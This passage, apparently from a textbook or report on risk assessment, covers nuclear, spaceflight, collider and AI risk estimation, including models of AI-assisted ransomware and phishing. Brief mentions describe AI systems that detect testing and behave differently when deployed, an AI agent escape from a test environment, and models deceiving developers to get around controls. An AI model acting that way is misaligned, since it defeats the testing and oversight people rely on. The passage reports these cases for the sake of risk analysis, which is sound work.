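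Part of the problem was sparse data and faulty statistics. Lewis's group also found that the study dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human behaviour, and that its calculations were hard for outsiders to follow and check. One of the group's main technical objections was to the way Rasmussen's team handled common-cause failures. When the team did not know how closely two failures were linked, it calculated the probability of both happening, first assuming complete independence and then complete dependence, and took the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product). Lewis's group saw no good reason why the true probability should equal that mean.

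The water plant shows why the geometric mean cannot replace an investigation of what two barriers have in common. The operator and the sensor would both fail 1 time in 500 if their failures were independent, and 1 time in 50 if the operator failed whenever the sensor did. The geometric mean of these two rates is about 1 in 160, which gives a yearly risk of 0.00003, only an eighth of the figure that includes the shared database.

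### Predicted and actual meltdowns

In January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the study's estimate of overall risk. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, when a stuck valve leaked coolant and the operators misread the situation. Rasmussen's team had not predicted that exact sequence, but they had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers, and the accident did much to restore the method's reputation.

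Commercial reactors worldwide have now operated for about 20,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, we would expect about one core to have melted. Five have: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. This count leaves out smaller meltdowns at early and experimental reactors. The three at Fukushima had the same cause, so it is fairer to count them as one accident, which makes three accidents compared with one expected. If the study's rate were right, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents.

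The estimate was therefore probably too low, perhaps by a factor of three, but the comparison is rough. Rasmussen's team studied two American designs, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet one. The United States has had one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years, which is consistent with the team's estimate of the risk. That estimate implies about a 22% chance of at least one meltdown over that many reactor-years. Engineers have also improved the plants since 1975, partly because of what such studies found.

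Fukushima supports Lewis's criticism more directly. The damaged reactors were the same general type as those at Peach Bottom. An earthquake cut the station off from the electricity grid. Its 13 emergency generators could back each other up only while the site stayed dry, and the tsunami that followed left only one working.

### Two estimates for the space shuttle

In the 1960s, General Electric calculated that NASA had less than a 5% chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home, though six of NASA's seven attempts to land there later succeeded. The low estimate led NASA to largely abandon numerical risk calculations and rely instead on examining the ways each part could fail.

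After the Challenger disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, asked NASA staff how likely they were to lose a shuttle on any given flight. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. This was hard to believe given the record of other rockets. A range safety officer had found that 121 of about 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or 1 in 24.

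Near the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts used a detailed PRA, informed by 30 years of flights, to recalculate the earlier risks. They put the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. By the last flights, it had fallen to about 1 in 90. At the early rates, NASA could have expected to lose two or three shuttles in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. The chance of losing one or none was about one in four, so either the crews were fairly lucky or the new estimate was somewhat too pessimistic. Either way, the engineers' estimates had been much more accurate than the managers'.

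### Ranking weaknesses and predicting accidents

Both histories suggest that PRA is better at finding a system's weakest points than at estimating its absolute risk. An error that affects every accident sequence equally, such as a pessimistic failure rate for all valves, distorts the total but leaves their ranking much the same. Starting in 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the owner of every American plant to search for weaknesses in this way, and the owners proposed more than 500 improvements.

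Around 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analyzed the risk from damage to the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. They combined the chance that debris would hit each area of tiles with the importance of the equipment underneath, and found that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk. They also identified insulation from the fuel tank as an important source of debris. NASA could use these results to decide which tiles to inspect first without knowing the exact risk of a flight.

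A ranking is still unreliable if the list behind it is incomplete. The foam that destroyed Columbia in 2003 broke a panel on the front edge of the wing, not a tile. At the water plant, an analyst who assumed that failures were independent would rank a better sensor equally with a better operator, and would never consider rewiring the database. This is one reason Naval Reactors relies less on probabilities than on large margins and tests. An assessor who receives a PRA can learn more from its assumptions about shared causes than from the final number, especially if that number is extremely small.

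### Why AI is harder

The weakest number in the water-plant calculation is the first, the rate at which the AI agent gives wrong commands. Pump manufacturers have records of thousands of pumps, but nobody has comparable records for a new AI agent. The utility could count wrong commands during a trial, but that count might be a poor guide to the rate after the developer updated the model.

An analyst also cannot derive the probability of an accident from the agent's parts. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails and combine the rates. A neural network has no such parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can also change with retraining, and a capable system may cause a failure in a way that no analyst has anticipated.

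They therefore ask assessors to choose a broad band for each probability, typically spanning a factor of ten, and to record their reasons. At the water plant, the assessors might estimate that wrong commands occur between 0.1 and 1 times a year. With the shared database included, harm would then occur between 0.00005 and 0.0005 times a year. This range is less precise than 0.00026, but it gives decision makers a better idea of how uncertain the estimate is.

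### Modelling the damage from AI-assisted crime

The most developed numerical models deal with people who misuse AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. In their cybersecurity example this gives 560 combinations, so they keep only the most plausible and important.
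2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these values for a world without AI, using past incidents.
4. Choose a measure of AI ability, such as the score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each value would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
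6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its plausible range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times.

The analyst estimates an attack's probability of success in the same way as the probability that every barrier at the water plant fails. An attacker must complete every necessary step, so the analyst joins the steps with an AND gate. If several techniques would achieve the same step and the attacker can try them all, the analyst joins them with an OR gate.

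In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They published the full calculation for ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. In these attacks, a criminal group breaks in through a flaw in a web application, steals the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands money.

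They began with about 700 criminal teams and individuals who use ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten people, 80 of those groups attacked firms of this size, 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and 10 of the 32 got in through software flaws. Each of these 10 groups made about 200 attempts a year, of which 6.4% succeeded, and each success cost the victim about $0.8 million. The total damage without AI was therefore about $102 million a year.

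Most of these inputs are rough. The plausible number of groups ranged from 1 to 40. The researchers estimated the number of attempts at 150 from the groups' workload, 350 from the number of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a group would need. For the last two estimates, they assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed. Using the model's own success rate of 6.4% would have raised the 350 to about 550. As a useful check, the researchers extended the groups' ransom income to everyone in the same business and got about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for all ransom payments in 2024.

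With the best AI of October 2025, the most likely damage was an estimated $103 million a year, almost the same as without AI. However, the 5th and 95th percentiles were $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold difference. For an AI system that could solve every task on the two benchmarks used, the most likely figure was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. Much more capable models have appeared since October 2025, so the estimates for that month's best AI are out of date.

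These results came from a language model playing five cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts also estimated the inputs for this scenario, and their answers implied a much larger increase in risk, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed closely on the probabilities of the individual steps but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened the gap.

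AI at the level of October 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It reduced the estimate for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts suggested that unreliable AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average, so part of the apparent fall may come from the way the model answered. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They hope that publishing numbers will let critics identify which inputs they dispute.

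The models also leave out improvements in defences and entirely new kinds of attack, and they assume that criminals can get around the AI developers' safeguards. Some of these choices raise the estimate and others lower it, so nobody can say whether the total is too high or too low.

### Bayesian networks

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend making more use of Bayesian networks. In these networks, arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Murray and colleagues also draw their models as Bayesian networks, but in a simplified form suited mainly to calculating the probability that a whole attack succeeds.

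A fuller network can account for shared causes and new evidence. At the water plant, one variable would be whether the corrected chlorine readings are false, with arrows to the operator's alarm and the shut-off valve. During an overdose that gets past the pump limit, the valve has about a 7% chance of staying open, counting both false readings and the sensor's own faults. If the operator has just failed to react, the readings are more likely to be false, and the chance that the valve stays open rises to about 36%. An analyst who treated the barriers as independent would still put it at 2%.

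Jackson and colleagues prefer these networks to fault trees because an analyst can update them as AI and its users change. They sketch one for phishing, in which the risk depends on the realism of the messages, the choice of targets, the degree of automation and the strength of defences. Evidence for the network could come from tests, crime reports and experts. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in automated AI phishing messages, about the same as for messages written by human experts and far above the 12% for ordinary phishing. They also cite industry figures that show four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as five years earlier, but these figures can't be used to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

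If ten yes-or-no variables in a network point to another, that variable's table needs 1,024 probabilities, and experts may have to guess most of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who respond to each other. Jackson and colleagues add that someone must keep revising the network's structure as well as its numbers. They propose several tests of quality, including whether its results match those of separate attack exercises and whether it would have predicted new incidents from earlier data.

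### Independence and other open problems

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, came out of a workshop where 22 specialists discussed what such models still lack. It reports that most current models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is "rarely justified". For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Five inputs form 10 pairs that might be linked, and the ransomware model's ten inputs form 45.

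Whether the steps in an attack are independent can greatly change its estimated chance of success. Suppose an attack has five steps and AI gives the attacker a 60% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time. If they are fully dependent, so that there is a 60% chance the AI is good enough for all five steps and a 40% chance it is good enough for none, the attack succeeds 60% of the time, nearly eight times as often.

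Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking experts to estimate each step assuming that the previous one succeeded and that the AI has a given benchmark score. They also draw all the inputs for each simulation from the same expert, so that a pessimist's answers stay together. But if benchmark scores understate how useful AI is to criminals, they probably do so for several steps at once. Links between estimates can also make errors cancel. In the ransomware model, a lower success rate implies more attempts for the known number of victims, so drawing the two values separately can exaggerate the uncertainty.

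Modelling every link would require even more guesses. The workshop's participants therefore favoured building several fairly simple models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Two models might give estimates of yearly damage that differ tenfold but identify the same safeguard as preventing the most harm. If they identified different safeguards, analysts could look for the assumption responsible. Comparing the models could not show that the total risk is below a limit, because they might all omit the same scenarios. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current estimates may be lower bounds for this reason.

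Nobody has yet validated these models against outcomes. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI modellers worry about have not happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime, victims hide attacks, reports rarely record whether AI was involved, and a baseline without AI will become harder to find as more criminals use AI. Researchers can still test individual inputs, for example by giving some novice hackers an AI system, leaving others without one, and comparing the difference in their success with the experts' prediction for that step.

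## Estimating risk when no accident has happened yet

A new technology has had few accidents, so assessors have little data to put into accident models. They can still learn something from a record without accidents, from near misses and from the judgement of specialists. When the estimated probability of an accident is very small, they also have to consider the chance that the analysis is wrong.

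### What a clean record shows

In the early 1990s, surgeons who had taken up keyhole surgery reported series of operations with no deaths. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned them that a complication that has never happened may still be possible. They recommended a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its probability is no higher than about 3/n.

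The rule follows from a short calculation. Suppose every trial has the same probability p of an accident, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without an accident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death could still have a true death rate of 1 in 100.

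*United States Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, a set of slides from Naval Reactors, reports 103 reactors in operation and 5,400 reactor-years without an accident. The upper limit on the accident rate is therefore 3/5,400, or 1 in 1,800 per reactor-year. At that rate, a fleet of 103 reactors would have an accident about every 17 years. By December 2024 the total had reached 7,600 reactor-years (Naval Reactors, 2025), which lowers the limit only to about 1 in 2,500. The Reactor Safety Study estimated the rate of meltdowns at a civilian plant at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. To show by accident-free operation alone that its own rate is below that, the navy would need 60,000 reactor-years, which would take its present fleet of 97 reactors another 540 years. Anyone who believes that naval reactors are safer than 1 in 2,500 must therefore rely on other evidence, such as the design margins and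 the inspections of used cores.

The true rate may be far below the limit, so treating the limit as a best estimate can lead to poor decisions. Suppose a plant must choose between an old type of valve that fails 1 time in 20 and a new type that has passed all 30 of its tests. The limit for the new valve is about 1 in 10, so a manager who compared the two figures would keep the old valve, even though the tests favour the new one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of this kind of mistake and recommends being "candid" instead of conservative, by using everything known about the valve, including how similar valves have performed. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when an analyst multiplies several such limits together, such as those for the barriers in an event tree.

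Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests of an AI system and sees no dangerous behaviour. The upper limit on the rate of dangerous behaviour is then 3 in 10,000, so a system that handles a million requests a day could still behave dangerously up to 300 times a day. At the invented water plant, an agent that adjusts the chlorine four times a day makes 1,460 decisions a year. For that agent, 10,000 clean tests cannot rule out 0.44 dangerous commands a year, which is only slightly below the 0.5 assumed in the event tree. Showing that the agent gives fewer than one such command in 100 years would take about 438,000 clean tests.

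Even these figures are valid only if future conditions resemble past ones. Ten thousand tests that are variations on 50 situations may provide little more evidence than 50 tests, for which the limit is 6%. Some AI systems also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use. The navy has a milder form of the same problem, since its clean record comes mostly from peacetime.

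### Near misses at nuclear plants

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so it was not damaged. The operators at Three Mile Island never learned of this, and 18 months later nearly the same sequence melted part of their reactor's core.

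The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began studying such events, which it calls accident precursors, in 1979. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to the Lewis group's review of the Reactor Safety Study and the inquiry into Three Mile Island, both of which recommended systematic analysis of operating experience. The navy's pyramid of small faults is based on a similar idea, but the commission's analysts also calculate how close each event came to a meltdown.

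US law requires nuclear plants to report failures of safety equipment and departures from their licence conditions. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes compliance as "virtually absolute", because government inspectors work at every plant and the penalties are severe. Specialists at the Idaho National Laboratory screen out about 85% of the reports. For each of the others, an analyst marks the broken equipment as failed in a probabilistic model of the plant and calculates the probability that the remaining barriers would have failed too. An event is a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million (some events must meet a higher threshold), and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

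The same method works for the water plant. Suppose the agent orders an overdose, the pump limit fails and the operator stops the pump in time. The analyst includes the chance that the operator would have failed, because the alarm might not have sounded. In the model with the shared database, 5.2% of the overdoses that get past the pump limit reach the town, so the near miss counts as about a twentieth of an accident. If it happened within four years of the agent's introduction, the estimated rate would be 0.013 accidents a year, or one in 77 years, compared with the model's one in 3,900. A single event isn't enough to establish a rate. But the model allowed for only one such failure of the pump limit in 200 years, so the engineers would have good reason to re-examine the model.

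The commission's first study did something similar for the whole industry. Its analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They used these to estimate a rate of 2.3 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. For 1980 and 1981, after plants had made changes in response to Three Mile Island, the figure fell to 0.16 per 1,000. Sattison advises against inferring longer trends from the precursor reports up to 1997, because the analysts repeatedly changed their models and their rules for choosing events.

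Another limit of the method is that a fall in the number of precursors doesn't establish that plants have become safer. The commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) identifies ten precursors in 2024 and 74 over ten years, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. But two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, so one more event of that size would raise the total risk considerably. The reports are more useful for identifying weak points. Sixteen precursors in the latest three years involved emergency diesel generators, which equals the highest number for any three-year period in the programme's history.

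### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain near Dulles Airport, outside Washington, killing everyone on board. *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a history by NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

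The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid for the Aviation Safety Reporting System and asked NASA to run it, since pilots are reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. Anyone may send a report. The FAA normally imposes no penalty on a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, with exceptions for crimes, accidents and repeat offenders. Analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter. NASA says these analysts have more than 175,000 flying hours between them. They have issued over 8,150 safety alerts since 1976, and NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity.

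The system now receives more than 10,000 reports a month. An increase could mean that flying has become more dangerous, or that more pilots trust the system. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), which covers a similar scheme for business aviation, concludes that the scheme's data can point to where risks are concentrated but cannot yet be used to measure how much the risk has changed. Nuclear analysts can learn more from their reports because reporting is compulsory and they have a model of every plant.

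### Incident reporting for AI

California has required developers of frontier AI models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. They have 15 days after discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian law but sets a general deadline of 72 hours. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents without undue delay since August 2025. A voluntary code suggests deadlines for the first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to someone's health.

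California's definition mostly covers accidents that have already hurt people. It includes the theft of a model or a loss of control over one if somebody is injured or killed, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The only near miss it clearly covers is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An escape like that of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which injured nobody, would have to materially increase catastrophic risk to count. A rule this narrow would not have required Davis-Besse to report its stuck valve.

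Public databases include more events but are less systematic. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites a count by Stanford University's AI Index of 233 documented incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. This 55% rise does not show that AI became more dangerous per use, because AI use also grew and more people were watching for failures. To calculate a rate, an assessor would need to know how often people used each system and what share of failures were documented.

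Estimating how close an AI incident came to disaster is harder still. When a diesel generator fails, a nuclear analyst knows which pumps and other power supplies remain available. Investigators can establish what an AI agent did when it broke out of a test environment, but they have no accepted model of what it might have done next. Incident reports can still reveal hazards that a team had not listed, or safeguards that failed together. They can also refute a confident prediction. For example, if a developer predicts one escape in 10,000 runs but sees three in the first 1,000, the prediction is almost certainly wrong.

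### How to ask experts for a probability

When records are insufficient, assessors use expert elicitation, a structured way to turn specialists' judgement into probabilities. The assessor first chooses a quantity that is measurable in principle. Experts can estimate how many dangerous doses the agent would order in 1,000 days of operation, for example, but "Is the agent safe?" is too vague. The assessor picks people with different backgrounds, gives them all the same evidence and questions them separately. Each expert usually gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The experts then compare their reasons and may revise their answers in private, so that a senior or talkative colleague has less influence. The assessor then combines the answers and keeps a record of each one.

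The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to decide how much weight each expert should get. The experts also answer ten or more test questions from their field, to which the assessor knows the answers and they do not. Cooke's method scores them on two things:

- **Calibration** measures how well the ranges match reality. If an expert answers 20 questions, about 18 of the true values should fall inside the 90% ranges. Someone who misses eight scores close to zero.
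- **Information** measures how narrow the ranges are, since an expert could catch every true value by making them uselessly wide.

The assessor multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and may give no weight to anyone whose calibration is too poor. Suppose one expert scores 0.4 for calibration and 1 for information, and another scores 0.001 and 2.5. Their weights are 0.4 and 0.0025. The second expert gives more precise answers but is wrong so often that the first counts 160 times as much.

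Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 professional studies that had used the method. They calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and tried them on the rest. The weighted answers beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that combines calibration and information. They did better because their ranges were narrower, although the simple average was slightly better calibrated. About seven in ten of the experts were so poorly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject their ranges. This supports testing experts before relying on them, at least when the test questions resemble the real one.

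Nobody has test questions of that kind for AI catastrophes. In their account of open problems in AI risk modelling, Jackson and colleagues note that specialists disagree about which scenarios are possible and how likely each one is. An assessor can test how accurately an expert predicts next year's AI abilities, but that may be a different skill from predicting whether AI will cause a disaster decades from now.

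### Surveys of AI catastrophe

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15% of those invited. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament with 80 experts on various global risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. It later had 11 people who were worried about AI debate 11 sceptics for eight weeks.

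| Study | Group | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey | AI researchers | AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Eight-week debate | Worried participants | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
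| Eight-week debate | Sceptics | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

All three studies are older than today's best models. The 2023 survey also shows how much a question's wording can affect the answers. Some of the researchers estimated the chance that people would lose control of AI and that this would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, although losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The average answers were well above the medians because some researchers gave very high probabilities.

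The tournament has since offered a partial test. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the AI experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups had also underestimated progress on other benchmarks. The AI experts, who worried more about catastrophe, were somewhat closer on the Olympiad question. Across all the short-term questions, however, participants' accuracy bore no clear relation to their estimates of extinction, so weighting those estimates by accuracy would not settle the dispute.

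In the eight-week debate, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The researchers looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. The most informative question they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap. Much of the disagreement was about how the world works over longer periods, with the sceptics expecting change to be slower and societies to have more time to adapt.

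An average of such answers depends heavily on how the assessor calculates it. The ordinary mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean is about 1.5%, and neither group believes either figure. When experts disagree about a pump's failure rate by a factor of two, their average is usually a sensible estimate. A disagreement by a factor of more than 150 suggests that they are using different theories, and the assessor needs to find out which assumptions they disagree on. Such a disagreement doesn't justify ignoring the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that waiting for better probabilities is also a decision, so risk managers often have to use contested ones taken from experts' qualitative judgements.

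### When the analysis may be wrong

Suppose a careful report concludes that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is only the probability if the report's reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

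The vertical bar means "given". The report supplies only P(X | A), which is one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

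To judge how common mistakes are, Ord and colleagues use a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depended on the arithmetic. These figures are only a rough guide to errors in a physicist's report, because many errors don't change the conclusion and many flawed papers are never retracted.

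The mistake can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age. He was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

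The argument has most force when the reported probability is tiny, because almost any correction will then raise it. If an expert puts the risk from AI at 5%, a flaw in the reasoning could mean the true risk is higher or lower. The argument also doesn't make every activity unacceptable. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, and reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should be trusted, the combined estimate is about one in ten million.

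A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the extra risk from a flawed argument. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if both are flawed, the extra risk falls from one in a million to one in a billion. The benefit is smaller when two teams use the same theory or data, because one error can undermine both arguments, just as one faulty sensor can disable two alarms.

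### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could become so hot that nitrogen nuclei in the air would fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, soon concluded that it could not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a full calculation in 1946, a year after the first test.

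They compared the energy that fusion would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Even with assumptions that strongly favoured fusion, the losses were always greater. At temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce, the losses were only about 1.6 times the energy released, though an effect they had left out would have increased this margin. They considered it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that the complexity of the argument made further work "highly desirable".

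Their report gives no probability. The well-known figure comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and the calculation gave a slightly lower figure. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, repeats the limit but says Compton would have left the project above it. However, no known wartime document contains such a calculation. Compton's own memoir, published three years before the interview, describes the fear without the number, and Bethe maintained that ignition had never been a real possibility. The figure may be Buck's misunderstanding or a remark Compton made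 from memory.

Even if Compton did set that limit, a calculation of heat losses alone could not show that the project met it. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the physics, the chance of ignition given a flaw would have to be below 0.3% to meet the limit. The physicists had several reasons to think that chance was much lower, but they could have been wrong. In 1954 Los Alamos designers expected a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

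### Particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which opened near New York in 2000, smashes particles together at almost the speed of light. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The main reply was that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars still exist. This argument uses the logic of the rule of three with an enormous number of trials.

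One influential analysis used cosmic-ray collisions to put the risk of a particle collider causing a catastrophe below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 0.3%, over a million times that limit.

RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the experts' reasoning. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to study the question would live on a planet that had escaped them, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The same problem applies to any accident that would leave nobody to record it, because a clean record is then poor evidence about the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If planets were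 often destroyed, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion a year. The experts had missed a flaw, as Ord and colleagues' argument predicts, but correcting it revealed no sign of danger.

The next worry was that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, might create a black hole. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments, and a mistake in one would not invalidate the others. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or grow so fast that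 similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano cited a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. No chain of human reasoning is that reliable. If there were a one in a million chance that all three arguments were wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the risk would be 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times Mangano's figure.

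Ord and colleagues did not think the LHC's safety report should be the final assessment of the risk. They used an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good basis for assuming a figure that low.

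This is the weakest part of their case, because a flaw in a safety report doesn't create a mechanism for destroying the planet, and the corrected RHIC analysis shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. Crease (2016) complains in *Unknown unknowns* that people who use unknown dangers as a reason to close colliders do science a disservice. The formula can't settle that dispute, because the answer depends on a probability that neither side can measure. But it does give reviewers a reason to spend less time refining a very small probability estimate and more time looking for mistakes in the argument behind it. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team make an objective assessment and another try to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other's work in repeated rounds.

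## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A decision maker needs a standard for acceptable risk, however accurate the estimate of an accident's probability. An assessor compares the estimate with a risk criterion, a stated level of risk above which the decision maker rejects an activity. Some criteria limit individual risk, the yearly chance that the activity kills a particular person. Others limit societal risk, the chance that a single accident kills many people. Two chemical plants, one beside a village and one beside a city, could pose the same risk to each neighbour, but an accident at the city plant could kill far more people.

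### Where the figures come from

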